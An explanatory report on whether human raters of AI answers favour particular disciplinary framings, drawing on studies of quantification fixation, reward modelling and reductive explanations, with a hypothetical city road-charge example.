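# How human raters judge AI answers framed by different disciplines

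## What is a disciplinary framing, and how is it rated?

Companies that build AI language models ask people, known as raters, to judge the models' answers. Raters score an answer or pick the better of two, and developers use these judgements to compare models and to train new ones to write the kind of answer that raters preferred. Many questions have no checkable answer, such as what a policy is worth or how to weigh competing values (Alexander and Kling, 2026, *Validity Without Ground Truth*).

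A disciplinary framing is the choice of concepts, evidence and standards, typical of one field, through which an answer presents a problem. For example, an economist and a lawyer can both write accurately about the same housing shortage and have hardly a sentence in common. Raters who compare two such answers are also choosing between disciplines, whether or not they notice. The worry is that they favour quantified, technical or familiar framings over analyses of who pays and who holds power, and that models trained on their choices learn the same preference.

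### Should a city charge drivers to enter its centre?

Suppose a resident puts this question to an AI model. (The money figures that follow are hypothetical; the American cases are real.)

A cost-benefit answer adds up the dollar value of the time drivers save on emptier roads and of cleaner air. It then subtracts the value of the trips people give up and the cost of running the cameras. The result is a net gain of $20 million a year, so the city should go ahead.

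A distributive analysis asks who gains and who loses, and by how much. Richer residents gain $45 million, because they drive at busy times and put a high value on a faster trip. Poorer residents, many of whom have no usable bus, lose $25 million. These figures don't contradict the cost-benefit answer, since 45 minus 25 is 20. They are the same estimate before anyone has added it up. (An economist who counts a poorer resident's dollar for more than a richer one's may reach a different total.)

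An institutional analysis looks at the rules, organisations and powers that produce a problem or decide whether a remedy works. For road pricing, that means asking who sets the charge, who controls the revenue and who can block the reform. Huang, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *California and USA Pricing Strategy Experiences*, reviewed nine American attempts at road pricing and found such questions decisive. Planners in Los Angeles produced a technically sound scheme for part of the city's west side, but it collapsed politically because they had no solid allies before they published it. New York introduced a charge, and in its first year vehicle entries fell by 11% and the scheme raised at least $500 million net. Huang and colleagues attribute its adoption to political moves by its backers, who tied the charge to a funding crisis in public transport and put the enabling law into the state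 budget.

The answers depend on each other more than their labels suggest. In the cost-benefit total, the charge cancels out because drivers lose exactly what the city collects. In the distributive breakdown, it can't cancel until someone specifies where the city spends the money, and who specifies that is an institutional matter. Huang and colleagues conclude that whether a charge falls hardest on the poor depends more on how the revenue is allocated than on how the toll is structured. *We need to know more about who benefits*, published by Resources, makes the related point that the costs are obvious to the drivers who pay, while the benefits are diffuse and depend on how the government spends the proceeds. *The political calculus of congestion pricing* (King, Manville and Shoup, 2007) argues that the political feasibility of a freeway charge also depends on who receives the revenue, and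 that the charge has the best chance if the money goes to the cities the freeways run through. So the city could shrink the hypothetical loss of $25 million by spending the revenue on buses.

Researchers can roughly count framings. *DOCKET* (2026) compares comments that people and the language model gpt-5-mini wrote on proposed US regulations, across 558 rulemaking files, and sorts each claim by type of argument. Procedural arguments made up 60.3% of the model's claims and 15.7% of the human ones. The shares were 4.5% and 26.6%, respectively, for normative arguments, which are about what is right or fair, and 5.1% and 13.6% for economic arguments. This is evidence against the assumption that language models argue like economists, but it covers only one model under a plain prompt. The study also includes no ratings of the comments, and its categories differ from the ones used here. For example,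 a complaint that poor drivers pay the most could count as economic or normative.

### Content and presentation

The content of a framing is the set of claims and considerations in the answer. Its presentation is how the writer expresses them, including the use of numbers or words, technical or everyday terms, length, reading difficulty, and how familiar the style feels. The two are easy to confuse because disciplines have their own writing styles. Economists tend to use numbers and sociologists often don't, so a rater who picks the economist's answer may prefer its economics or only its use of numbers.

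The city charge shows that the two can come apart:

| Framing | In figures | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | The charge brings a net gain of $20 million a year. | The gains outweigh the costs. |
| Distributive | Richer residents gain $45 million and poorer residents lose $25 million. | Richer residents gain and poorer residents lose. |
| Institutional | The plan needs eight of fifteen council votes, and the state keeps 60% of the revenue. | The council can block the plan, and the state keeps most of the revenue. |

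An answer can be both quantified and distributive. The distributive answer has twice as many dollar figures as the cost-benefit one. A finding that people favour numbers would therefore imply that they neglect whatever the writer left in words. In practice that may often be distribution or institutions, but the finding alone wouldn't imply that people neglect distribution. Moving from words to figures also changes the information as well as its look, because "The gains outweigh the costs" leaves out how large the gain is.

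Most studies of AI ratings vary how an answer is presented. The cleanest method uses counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ in a single feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In one example, the plain version said that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the jargon version used the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". A language model first rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to undo the change. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that both texts carried the traces that rewriting leaves. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 sampled pairs, and the majority decided.

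Disciplinary framing is harder to isolate than jargon. A writer can remove the jargon from a sentence about exercise and leave the claim more or less unchanged, but can't turn a cost-benefit answer into an institutional one without changing the claims, because its claims make it institutional. Researchers can only hold accuracy, length, style and the number of figures as equal as possible, and accept that some differences of substance remain.

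Wording alone can change a rating, which is why the controls matter. In a small survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 participants rated the harmfulness of prompts from 1 to 100, including two pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between versions. This is weak evidence of how large the effect is, because the survey had so few participants and only one of the two pairs showed a statistically significant difference. "Framing" in that study also means surface wording, which counts as presentation in this report.

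### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

The simplest rating is a score for one answer, such as 1 to 5. Many consumer products collect only a thumbs up or down. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes relative judgements as the common practice for training. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes on a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually reduce the graded judgement to a win or loss before they train on it. Raters compare only the answers they are shown, so the winner may not be a good answer, and a rater who never sees an institutional answer to the city's question can't prefer one.

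*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service of this kind that the French government runs. A visitor types any question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the site names the models only after the visitor votes. Unpaid visitors had cast more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Many of their questions invite competing framings. Business and economics account for 10.1% of the classified topics, social issues and human rights for 6.9%, and politics and government for 6.4%. The vote alone doesn't show whether the visitor preferred the winning answer for its economics or its tone.

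A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points, that the rater uses to mark an answer. The marks record why an answer scored well. A reader can work out which of two answers wins from their scores under the same rubric, but can't tell from the win alone which criteria the answer met, a difference that *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts in formal terms. However, the rubric's author must decide in advance what counts. If the rubric for the city charge awards points for a net benefit estimate and none for identifying who loses, the distributive answer gets no credit for its main contribution, however much the rater values it.

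In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers used both pairwise comparisons and rubrics to judge work on 30 legal tasks. A language model had written work for each task at three deliberately different levels of quality. The lawyers' pairwise choices recovered the intended order far better than their rubric scores did (an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150, where 1 is perfect agreement) and took less than half the time. This is a strong result for comparisons, but the intended order came from the researchers' instructions to the model, so the result doesn't show which method would catch a missing consideration that nobody had planned for. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that each method is itself a definition of quality, so there is no neutral standard for choosing between them. Studies can also combine methods. In *EuroExec* (2026), expert evaluators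 ranked AI answers to 413 business decision questions, scored them on a rubric and went through a checklist, which took more than 4,000 hours.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A developer can't ask a person about every answer a model writes during training. The usual solution is a reward model: a second model, trained on the comparisons to predict which answer a rater would prefer. It reads a question and an answer and returns one number, the reward. The link between those numbers and the raters' choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

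$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here *P*(A ≻ B) is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, and *r* with the subscript A or B is the reward of that answer. The chance that A wins depends only on how far A's reward lies above B's. It is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 73% when A's is higher by 1. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change this chance, as Lambert points out, so a reward has meaning only in comparison with another.

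Training runs the formula in reverse. For each pair the developer knows which answer the rater chose, and adjusts the reward model to make that choice more probable. The quantity to minimise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

The loss is close to zero when the model gives a high probability to the answer the rater chose, and large when it gives that answer a low probability. Over many similar pairs, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of A matches the share of raters who chose A, so even a slight preference among raters produces a gap in reward. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of training data and found that when only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. If nothing else distinguished the answers, the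 best-fitting gap would be about 0.18 in favour of jargon. Real answers differ in other ways too, so this figure only illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate of jargon's effect on reward. How much such a gap changes a model's answers depends on the later stages of training.

Everything a rater responded to, including the disciplinary framing, goes into the one number. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things it compresses, along with the rater's own culture and the way the interface framed the choice. If raters choose the cost-benefit answer about the city charge seven times in ten, the reward model will learn to score similar answers higher, whether raters preferred the economics, the dollar figure or the shorter paragraphs.

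### More relevant by what standard?

If raters choose the cost-benefit answer seven times in ten, that is a bias only if the answer should have won less often. Deciding how often it should win requires a standard, and there are at least three reasonable ones.

Which framing is better depends partly on what the user asked. If the resident wanted to know whether the charge is worth it for the city as a whole, the total of $20 million answers the question, and raters are right to prefer it. That total would not answer a question about whether the charge is fair.

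Another is what affected people need. A cleaner who drives to work at six in the morning needs to know that people like her stand to lose, and so does a councillor who might compensate them. The total doesn't help either of them, even if it is all the user asked for.

The remaining standard is which answer best predicts outcomes, and that depends heavily on the outcome. A traffic engineer's model is probably the best guide to the number of cars on the road next year, but the institutional answer is probably a better guide to whether the charge will ever start. Huang and colleagues recount how staff at San Diego's regional planning agency proposed a charge on road use shortly before an election, without doing enough work to win their board's support. The board removed the charge, which no estimate of its net benefit would have predicted.

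None of the standards belongs to one discipline, and they can conflict on a single question. Who gets to choose among them depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method just described.) Raters may extend the judgement of the system's designers to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may hold some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public. OpenAI's researchers gave raters the first role in 2022, when they wrote that they were aligning their model to their own preferences and favoured raters who agreed with them. The same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne reads as treating them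 as a source of evidence.

If raters are there to stand in for the designers, a lean towards cost-benefit answers is an error when the designers would have chosen otherwise. If raters are there as evidence of fact, it is an error when the favoured answer is less accurate or predicts worse. If they have authority, a charge of bias is much harder to support, because the preference of a representative group partly sets the standard. A critic then has to object to who was in the group or what they were shown. In practice, raters' instructions often don't make clear which role they have. Coyne suspects that the resulting ratings mix guesses about company policy, personal opinion and attempts at the truth.

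A consistency test can reveal one kind of fault without a full answer to these questions. Suppose raters prefer the distributive answer when its figures are on display, but turn against it when the same information is presented less conveniently. Any standard that concerns only content must count one of the two verdicts as wrong. Alexander and Kling borrow similar tests from economists' surveys on the value of public goods, and they warn that passing them shows that answers are coherent, not that they are correct.

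### What evidence there is

No one appears to have published a direct test of disciplinary framing, which would give raters AI answers to the same question, matched for accuracy and style, that differ only in framing. The closest studies each vary something else. PsyPost's *Liberals trust experts more than conservatives but expert labels still matter* reports an online experiment in which 1,054 American adults read claims about immigration, taxation, genetically modified food and climate change. Some saw the claim attributed to an expert from a named field, such as an economist or a sociologist, and others to a "scientist". The experiment varied the label on a claim but not its reasoning.

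*SurveyLens* (2026) studies AI-written reviews of academic literature. Experts asked to pick the best-fitting rubric chose the one tailored to their field more often than the 33.3% expected from guessing, and the difference was statistically significant. This is good evidence that experts in different disciplines judge AI text by different standards, but it doesn't show which discipline's text an ordinary rater would prefer. There may also be no single type of ordinary rater. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) uses an automated method to identify the features that raters reward, and finds that these features differ from one collection of ratings to another.

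The rest of the evidence is less direct. Studies of people rating AI answers involve the right task but mostly vary how the answers are presented. Psychologists have run well-controlled experiments on how people respond to numbers and to explanations from more basic sciences, but usually without AI answers. Research on experts and novices bears on whether trained raters would choose differently from untrained ones. Funding and publication records show real choices between disciplines, but the people choosing are specialists with careers in one of them, and they judge whole research projects rather than a few paragraphs.

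## Do people give more weight to what is put in numbers?

When one answer about the city charge gives a dollar total and another makes its case in words, the figure itself may sway the rater. Psychologists have tested this effect with simpler choices. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants. Participants typically chose between two options, each better than the other on one attribute. One attribute, picked at random, appeared as a number, and the other appeared as words, icons or a bar.

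People chose an option more often when the attribute it was better on was given in numbers. Chang and colleagues call this quantification fixation. By their count, 20 of the 21 experiments show it, and the remaining one tests a rival explanation.

### Hotels, promotions and charities

In the hotel experiment, 1,000 people chose between Hotel Luxe, with five stars at $400 a night, and Hotel Milton, with three stars at $100. Everyone knew that prices on the website ran from $100 to $500 and ratings from one star to five. Half saw the rating as a number and the price as a row of cash symbols, and the other half saw the price as a number and the rating as a row of stars. People chose Luxe 51.6% of the time when they saw the rating as a number and 33.0% of the time when they saw the price as a number.

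All eight experiments in the main paper found a gap of this kind:

| Choice | Option counted | Chosen when its stronger attribute is in numbers | Chosen when its weaker attribute is in numbers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Better rated, dearer | 51.6% | 33.0% | 18.6 |
| Summer intern | Better at management, worse at calculus | 83.8% | 68.9% | 14.9 |
| Conference site | Better connected, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% | 17.2 |
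| Promotion | Likelier to advance, likelier to leave | 44.2% | 21.8% | 22.4 |
| Online worker to hire | Better at a maths game, worse at an angles game | 66.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
| Charity, in person | Better on finances, worse on culture | 56.7% | 41.4% | 15.3 |
| Park project, easy numbers | More benefit, less efficient | 84.1% | 75.0% | 9.1 |
| Charity, national US sample | Better on finances, worse on culture | 56.0% | 25.9% | 30.1 |

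The promotion experiment also measured what people chose when both attributes were in the same format. Its 2,000 participants played a manager deciding which of two software engineers to promote. One had a 95% likelihood of advancement and a 70% likelihood of staying with the company, and the other had 80% and 90%. When both attributes were in numbers, 27.9% chose the engineer who was likelier to advance. When both were in words, 32.7% did, which was not a statistically significant difference. Putting only advancement in numbers raised the share to 44.2%, and putting only retention in numbers lowered it to 21.8%. Mixing formats distorted the choice, even though participants could see what each phrase meant ("Almost certain = 95%").

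In the hiring experiment, participants hired a real online worker and earned five cents for each trivia question the worker had answered correctly. Scores on a maths game predicted trivia performance better than scores on an angles game. Participants who saw the angles score as a number chose the worker with the weaker maths score more often than those who saw the maths score as a number (45.5% against 33.5%), and they earned 6% less. Because the choice had a checkable outcome, this is the clearest evidence that giving more weight to numbers is an error and not just a change of taste. Most policy questions that people ask AI models don't have an outcome that can be checked this way.

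Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. Chang and colleagues advertised a vote on Facebook and Instagram to decide which environmental charity would receive $1,000. The charity with the better finances won 48.3% of the votes when finances were given in numbers and 35.6% when culture was given in numbers instead. But only 236 of the planned 1,000 people voted, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.065).

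The two formats also didn't always convey the same information. In the national charity experiment, the median participant read a bar filled to 96% as 93%, so the leading charity's advantage on finances looked smaller as a bar than as a number. This may explain part of the 30-point gap, the largest in the table. Chang and colleagues point out that the direction of such misreadings varied across experiments. Participants in the promotion and conference experiments saw a printed translation of every phrase, which avoided the problem, and there were still gaps of 22 and 17 points.

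### Two parks and a public budget

In the experiment closest to a policy question, 2,000 people were asked to imagine a city where residents vote on part of the public budget. Two projects would each build a park in a neighbourhood that had none. In the scenario, volunteers had scored each project out of 100 for community benefit and for efficiency. One project scored 75 on benefit and 25 on efficiency, and the other scored 25 on benefit and 75 on efficiency.

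Chang and colleagues varied which attribute was a number and also how easy the number was to read. Half of the participants saw 75/100 and 25/100. The rest saw the same proportions written as 51/68 and 23/92. These are the shares that chose the project with the higher benefit:

| | Benefit in numbers | Efficiency in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy numbers (75/100, 25/100) | 84.1% | 75.0% |
| Hard numbers (51/68, 23/92) | 72.7% | 78.4% |

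Quantifying benefit rather than efficiency raised support for the high-benefit park by 9.1 points with easy numbers but lowered it by 5.7 points with hard ones. Chang and colleagues describe the effect as attenuated, but these figures show a reversal, and a simple test of the difference gives a *p*-value of about 0.04. The reversal probably deserves little weight, because in a repeat with scores of 90 and 75, reported in the *Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"*, hard numbers only shrank the effect, from about 34 points to about 25. Hard numbers reliably weaken quantification fixation, but it is unclear whether they can reverse it.

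More than 70% of participants chose the high-benefit park in every condition, even when efficiency was in numbers. The effect was larger in another version, which had closer scores (90 and 75), a forced ten-second wait and tick marks on the bars. In that version, 85.6% chose the high-benefit park when benefit was in numbers and 58.0% did when efficiency was. The experiments differed in several ways, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that format matters most when a person is close to undecided.

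The attributes are also rather limited for this report's purposes. "Benefit to the community" was a total score that left out who would benefit, and participants read no written argument for either park.

### Comparison fluency

Chang and colleagues explain the effect by comparison fluency, which is how easy it is, and feels, to use a piece of information to judge a difference. A manager choosing between two engineers has to judge how far apart they are on each attribute. The manager can subtract 80% from 95%, but must first turn "almost certain" and "very good chance" into some sort of quantity to compare them. When a difference is easy to judge, people become more sensitive to its size and then give that attribute more weight.

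The paper has no formula for this, but a weighted sum captures the idea. The engineer who is likelier to advance leads by 15 points on advancement and trails by 20 on retention, so the overall advantage is

$$V = 15\,w_{\text{advance}} - 20\,w_{\text{retain}}$$

where each *w* is the weight that a manager gives to an attribute. With equal weights, *V* is negative and the other engineer gets the promotion. It becomes positive only if advancement has more than a third more weight than retention. Putting advancement alone in numbers raises its weight, which tips over the managers who were already near that line and leaves the others where they were. If both attributes are in numbers, both weights rise together and the choice stays roughly the same, as it did in the experiment.

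The results with harder numbers support this account, since 51/68 is as much a number as 75/100 but is harder to compare. So do the numeracy results from the national charity experiment. The gap averaged 30 points, and it widened by about ten percentage points for each additional point on a six-point scale of subjective numeracy, which is how comfortable a person feels with numbers. Objective numeracy, or skill with numbers, made no detectable difference. That null result is weaker than it looks, because the test had only four questions and participants answered an average of 1.25 correctly, which leaves little room to separate the skilled from the unskilled.

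Two further experiments asked participants how easy each kind of information was to use, and how comfortable and confident they had felt using it. People rated the numbers as easier to use, but these ratings explained less than a fifth of the effect. Adjusting for them reduced it from 29.5 points to 25.6 in one experiment and from 35.4 to 29.0 in the other. People may be poor judges of what they found easy, especially since they answered after they had chosen. Still, the evidence better supports comparison fluency as one cause than as the whole explanation, and Chang and colleagues say that the effect probably has several causes. They also can't separate how easy numbers are to compare from how easy they feel.

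### What else could explain it?

Participants might take a number as a hint that an attribute matters, because someone chose to measure it. To test this, the researchers showed 500 people the layout of a restaurant listing with the values left blank and asked whether cost or distance mattered more. When cost was to be shown in dollars, 72.4% chose it, compared with 76.4% when it was to be shown as icons. This difference is small and in the opposite direction from what the hypothesis predicts. In the matching choice between restaurants, format had shifted choices by 26 percentage points.

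Precision doesn't explain the effect. "$35" sounds more exact than a row of symbols, but the effect was the same size when the researchers replaced single figures with ranges, such as $25 to $45 for a main course. Familiarity doesn't explain it either. In the internship experiment, one grade appeared as a letter and the other as a percentage range, both familiar to anyone who has been to an American school, and the gap was still 15 points.

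Memory is harder to rule out as an explanation. Participants recalled 93.3% of the values they had seen as numbers and 91.7% of the others, a tiny difference that was marginally significant. Better recall of one attribute didn't predict choosing the option that was better on it, but four in five participants recalled both kinds of value equally well, so the experiment could hardly have detected such a link.

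People might also underestimate differences shown as bars. When the researchers asked participants to compare the two differences before choosing, 77.6% correctly judged them equal, and the question did not reduce the effect.

The remaining possible explanation is that people may avoid ambiguous information, whose exact meaning they have to guess. Chang and colleagues rule this out because the effect persisted when they printed the translations. However, *Words or Numbers?* (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025) suggests that ambiguity still matters when nobody supplies a translation. The researchers gave 200 British participants lottery tickets worth £2 or nothing and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell. Some read the chance of winning as a percentage and others as a phrase from the reports of the UN's climate panel. Even people whose own translation of a phrase was close to the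 intended number asked for 14 pence less when a 50% chance was described as "about as likely as not", and 23 pence less when a 75% chance was described as "likely". There was no reliable difference at 1%, 25% or 99%.

This is modest evidence, since only 51 people saw percentages and the raw comparisons at 50% and 75% fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It also comes from a different task, with one ticket at a time and no trade-off between attributes. But it still fits with the work by Chang and colleagues. Their printed translations removed the ambiguity of the words but not the difference in how easy words and numbers are to use. Both remain in ordinary writing, and an AI answer that calls a reform "likely" to fail rarely defines "likely". No independent team appears to have published a direct replication or critique of quantification fixation.

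Chang and colleagues note a still untested explanation, that people may trust numbers more or assume that experts do. This could matter a great deal for AI answers, where people may take a figure as a sign that the model did some research.

### Stories against statistics

Older research suggests the opposite. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists have long considered numbers pallid compared with vivid stories, and that the story of one victim draws more empathy than statistics about many. This would put the quantified answer at a disadvantage.

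The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. A story about one victim adds a person, a situation and a reason to care that the statistic lacks, while a bar filled to 75% adds nothing to a score of 75/100. Researchers who study stories give people different information and measure how much it moves them. Chang and colleagues held the information as constant as they could and found that people gave more weight to the version that was easier to compare. Even their charity experiments, where a story might have been powerful, compared numbers with bar graphs rather than with stories about individuals.

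So numbers should get more weight when a person is trading one attribute against another and the alternative is a bland phrase such as "moderate score", while a story should get more weight when the person is deciding whether to care about something at all. Many AI answers fall between these two cases. "Poorer residents lose" is as bland as "moderate score", but a paragraph about a cleaner who can't afford the charge and has no bus at six in the morning is a story. An experiment that grouped both as "verbal" would miss this difference.

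The kind of question may also matter. Chang and colleagues suspect that people resist numbers when putting a figure on something feels distasteful, as in moral decisions or the choice of a romantic partner, but they didn't test this. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports experiments in which quantities influenced people more when they saw the treatments together than when they saw them one after another. Quantities also had more influence when people had to state a value that would make two treatments equally acceptable than when they chose or rated. Qualities that were easy to assess mattered more in choices, ratings and one-at-a-time judgements.

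It is hard to predict how this applies to people rating AI answers. Seeing two answers together should favour quantities, but making a simple choice between them should favour qualities that are easy to judge. Scoring one answer at a time doesn't remove quantification fixation. When Chang and colleagues showed people a single hotel and asked whether they would book it, 72.4% would book Luxe when its rating was given as a number, compared with 40.2% when its price was. The format made no significant difference to whether people would book Milton.

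### A costed answer against a verbal one

Applying these results to raters is inference. The participants compared options described by a pair of scores, and raters compare texts.

In the experiments, both options had a number for the same attribute, so people could subtract one from the other. This step is central to comparison fluency, but raters can't do it if one answer estimates that the city charge would bring a net gain of $20 million a year and the other explains in words that the council can block the charge. The single-hotel experiment is closer to this situation, because a number influenced people there even with no second number to compare it to. But those participants knew the range of possible prices and ratings, while few raters know whether $20 million is a lot for a city to gain from a road charge.

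The effect applies more directly to a rater's opinion of the policy. If an answer puts the gains in dollars and mentions in a sentence that poorer residents lose, the rater should give the gains more weight than if both were in words, and so view the charge more favourably. An answer recommending the charge would then be rated higher if raters favour answers that recommend policies they support. The experiments support the change in opinion but not the effect on ratings.

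Quantification fixation predicts that people give more weight to considerations put in numbers, which does not imply that they like any text with numbers in it. Giving a cost in numbers may even count against an answer. Luxe lost bookings when its price was in numbers because $400 a night was its weak point. Similarly, an answer that recommends a new bus network and gives its benefits in words may be rated lower if it gives the cost in dollars than if it describes the cost in words too.

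One study of real AI answers is consistent with that distinction. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people. They found that a higher density of numbers and capitalised words had almost no association with how factual people thought the chosen answer was (a standardised coefficient of 0.01, against 0.09 for length). If numbers made answers seem more authoritative in general, the association should have been stronger. However, the measure is crude because it counts names as well as numbers and ignores whether a number is relevant to the decision.

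If the numeracy result holds for texts, an answer with cost estimates will most sway raters who feel comfortable with numbers. A developer who recruits people confident with numbers to judge economic questions might therefore strengthen the effect. Testing raters' arithmetic wouldn't obviously help, since objective skill didn't reduce the effect in the charity experiment.

When both answers carry numbers, most of the advantage should disappear. In the promotion experiment, quantifying both attributes led to about the same choices as quantifying neither. A writer who puts the losses of poorer residents in dollars could therefore restore some of the weight that words cost them. (Whether raters then value such distributive results properly is a separate matter.)

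One figure can still be easier to use than another. A single total of $20 million is easier to take in than a gain of $45 million for one group and a loss of $25 million for another, much as 75/100 is easier than 51/68. Units can also affect the comparison. In *The Measurement-Unit Bias*, British participants stated how far they would travel to save a given amount of money, and those who answered in metres gave shorter distances than those who answered in miles. The larger numbers apparently made the same journey feel longer. Similarly, a charge of $1,250 a year may seem larger to a rater than one of $5 a day, even though a driver who pays $5 on 250 days a year spends the same amount.

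## Do explanations from more technical sciences get higher marks?

Technical material can raise a rating without helping the reader at all, whereas a dollar total at least helps the reader compare two options, even if they then give it too much weight. To show this, psychologists take an explanation of a scientific finding and add a sentence from a more basic science that explains nothing further. If people then rate the explanation more highly, they are responding to something other than how well it explains.

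The research started with neuroscience. In 2008 the psychologist Deena Skolnick Weisberg and four colleagues published *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, in which people rated good and bad explanations of well-established psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans trace the curse to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which identifies where it happens but not why.

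Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*. The 81 novices rated bad explanations higher when they included neuroscience, and so did the 22 students taking a cognitive neuroscience course. The 48 neuroscience experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones.

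*Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) describes flaws in the original design. The versions with neuroscience were longer, and the extra words broke up the bad explanations, which may have hidden their circularity. "The curse happens because people make more mistakes" is obviously circular, but the circularity is easier to miss when one sentence attributes the curse to the frontal lobe and the repetition comes in the next.

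Fernandez-Duque and colleagues ran four experiments with 385 students, moving the neuroscience into a separate sentence at the end of the explanation. It still raised ratings, this time for both good and bad explanations. Adding pictures of brain scans did not raise them further. Ratings were higher with irrelevant neuroscience than with irrelevant social science, so length alone can't explain the effect. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) tested 322 participants and found that length and neuroscience each raised ratings independently.

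In another of their experiments, 255 people compared a good explanation directly with a bad one, which is the closest this research comes to the pairwise comparisons that AI raters make. According to the summary in *Idea Technology and Ideology*, people generally picked the good explanation unless only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. Any reference to the brain was enough to have this effect, even without technical vocabulary, which suggests that people were responding to the field and not just to its jargon.

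### Six sciences and a lizard

Neuroscience might be a special case, or people might like any explanation that brings in a more basic science (a reductive explanation). Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested the broader idea in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*. They ordered six sciences, from social science at the top through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry to physics at the bottom. Patrick Ammerman, writing for the University of Pennsylvania, says they based the order on which fields cite each other most, and partly on intuition.

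The researchers wrote four explanations for each of 24 findings. In one of the biology items, male anole lizards bob their heads to attract females, but bob faster when another male is near. The good explanation was that males are territorial and treat other males as a threat, so the bobbing is a sign of aggression. The bad one was that males are looking for mates and that bobbing is common in the mating season. The reductive version of each added the same sentence, which linked aggressive behaviour to testosterone and other hormones. For physics, which has no more fundamental science to draw on, the additions referred to smaller particles or more fundamental forces. The four explanations for a finding differed in length by at most four words.

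After attention checks, 259 participants remained, of whom 147 were workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 112 were undergraduates. Each rated 12 explanations from -3 (very poor) to +3 (very good). Everyone saw both good and bad explanations, but each person's explanations were either all reductive or all plain.

| Average rating | Reductive | Plain |
|---|---|---|
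| All explanations | 1.26 | 1.04 |
| Bad explanations, online workers | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Good explanations, online workers | 1.80 | 1.71 |
| Social science explanations | 0.90 | 1.13 |

Good explanations averaged 1.76 and bad ones 0.53, so quality mattered between five and six times as much as the reductive sentence. To compare these gaps with other studies, it helps to divide each by the spread of the ratings:

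$$d = \frac{\text{average with the feature} - \text{average without it}}{\text{standard deviation of the ratings}}$$

This gives about 0.12 for the reductive sentence and 0.72 for quality. The evidence for the smaller effect is also weak. Hopkins and colleagues estimated it at 0.21 points on the rating scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.42, which only just excludes zero. When they analysed each science separately, the improvement was statistically significant only for psychology, and was marginal for physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience.

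Among online workers, the group most like paid raters, the reductive sentence raised ratings of bad explanations by 0.47 points and good ones by 0.09. Undergraduates rated bad explanations lower overall than the online workers did, and the sentence's effect on their ratings did not differ reliably between bad and good explanations.

Bad explanations may have deserved some of their higher marks. Experts checked that the added sentences explained nothing further, but the lizard item leaves room for doubt. The correct explanation is aggression, which the bad version mentions only in the added sentence about hormones. An attentive reader could work out the right answer from that hint and fairly give the text a higher mark. This objection applies to one item and perhaps a few others, and it wouldn't explain why the added sentences would raise the marks of a good explanation.

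### The exception for social science

Social science explanations scored lower when they included psychology (0.90) than when they did not (1.13). This drop is as large as the average gain across all six sciences. Since each participant rated the same number of explanations from each science, the average gain for the other five sciences must have been about 0.3 points.

The exception matters here because social scientists do most distributive and institutional analysis. The experiment does not support the prediction that people would tend to prefer an answer about the habits of individual drivers to one about who controls the revenue from a city's road charge, as they would if they always preferred the more basic science. The results point slightly the other way. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people dislike explanations at the level of the individual person. That would explain why people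 like a psychological explanation more when neuroscience moves it away from the person, and a social explanation less when psychology brings the person in.

This result is tentative. Hopkins and colleagues show that the reductive sentence had a different effect in social science than in psychology, but they don't report whether the drop in social science was statistically significant on its own. The result also rests on only four findings. Ammerman describes the later journal version as finding a preference for reductive details across all the sciences, and mentions no exception.

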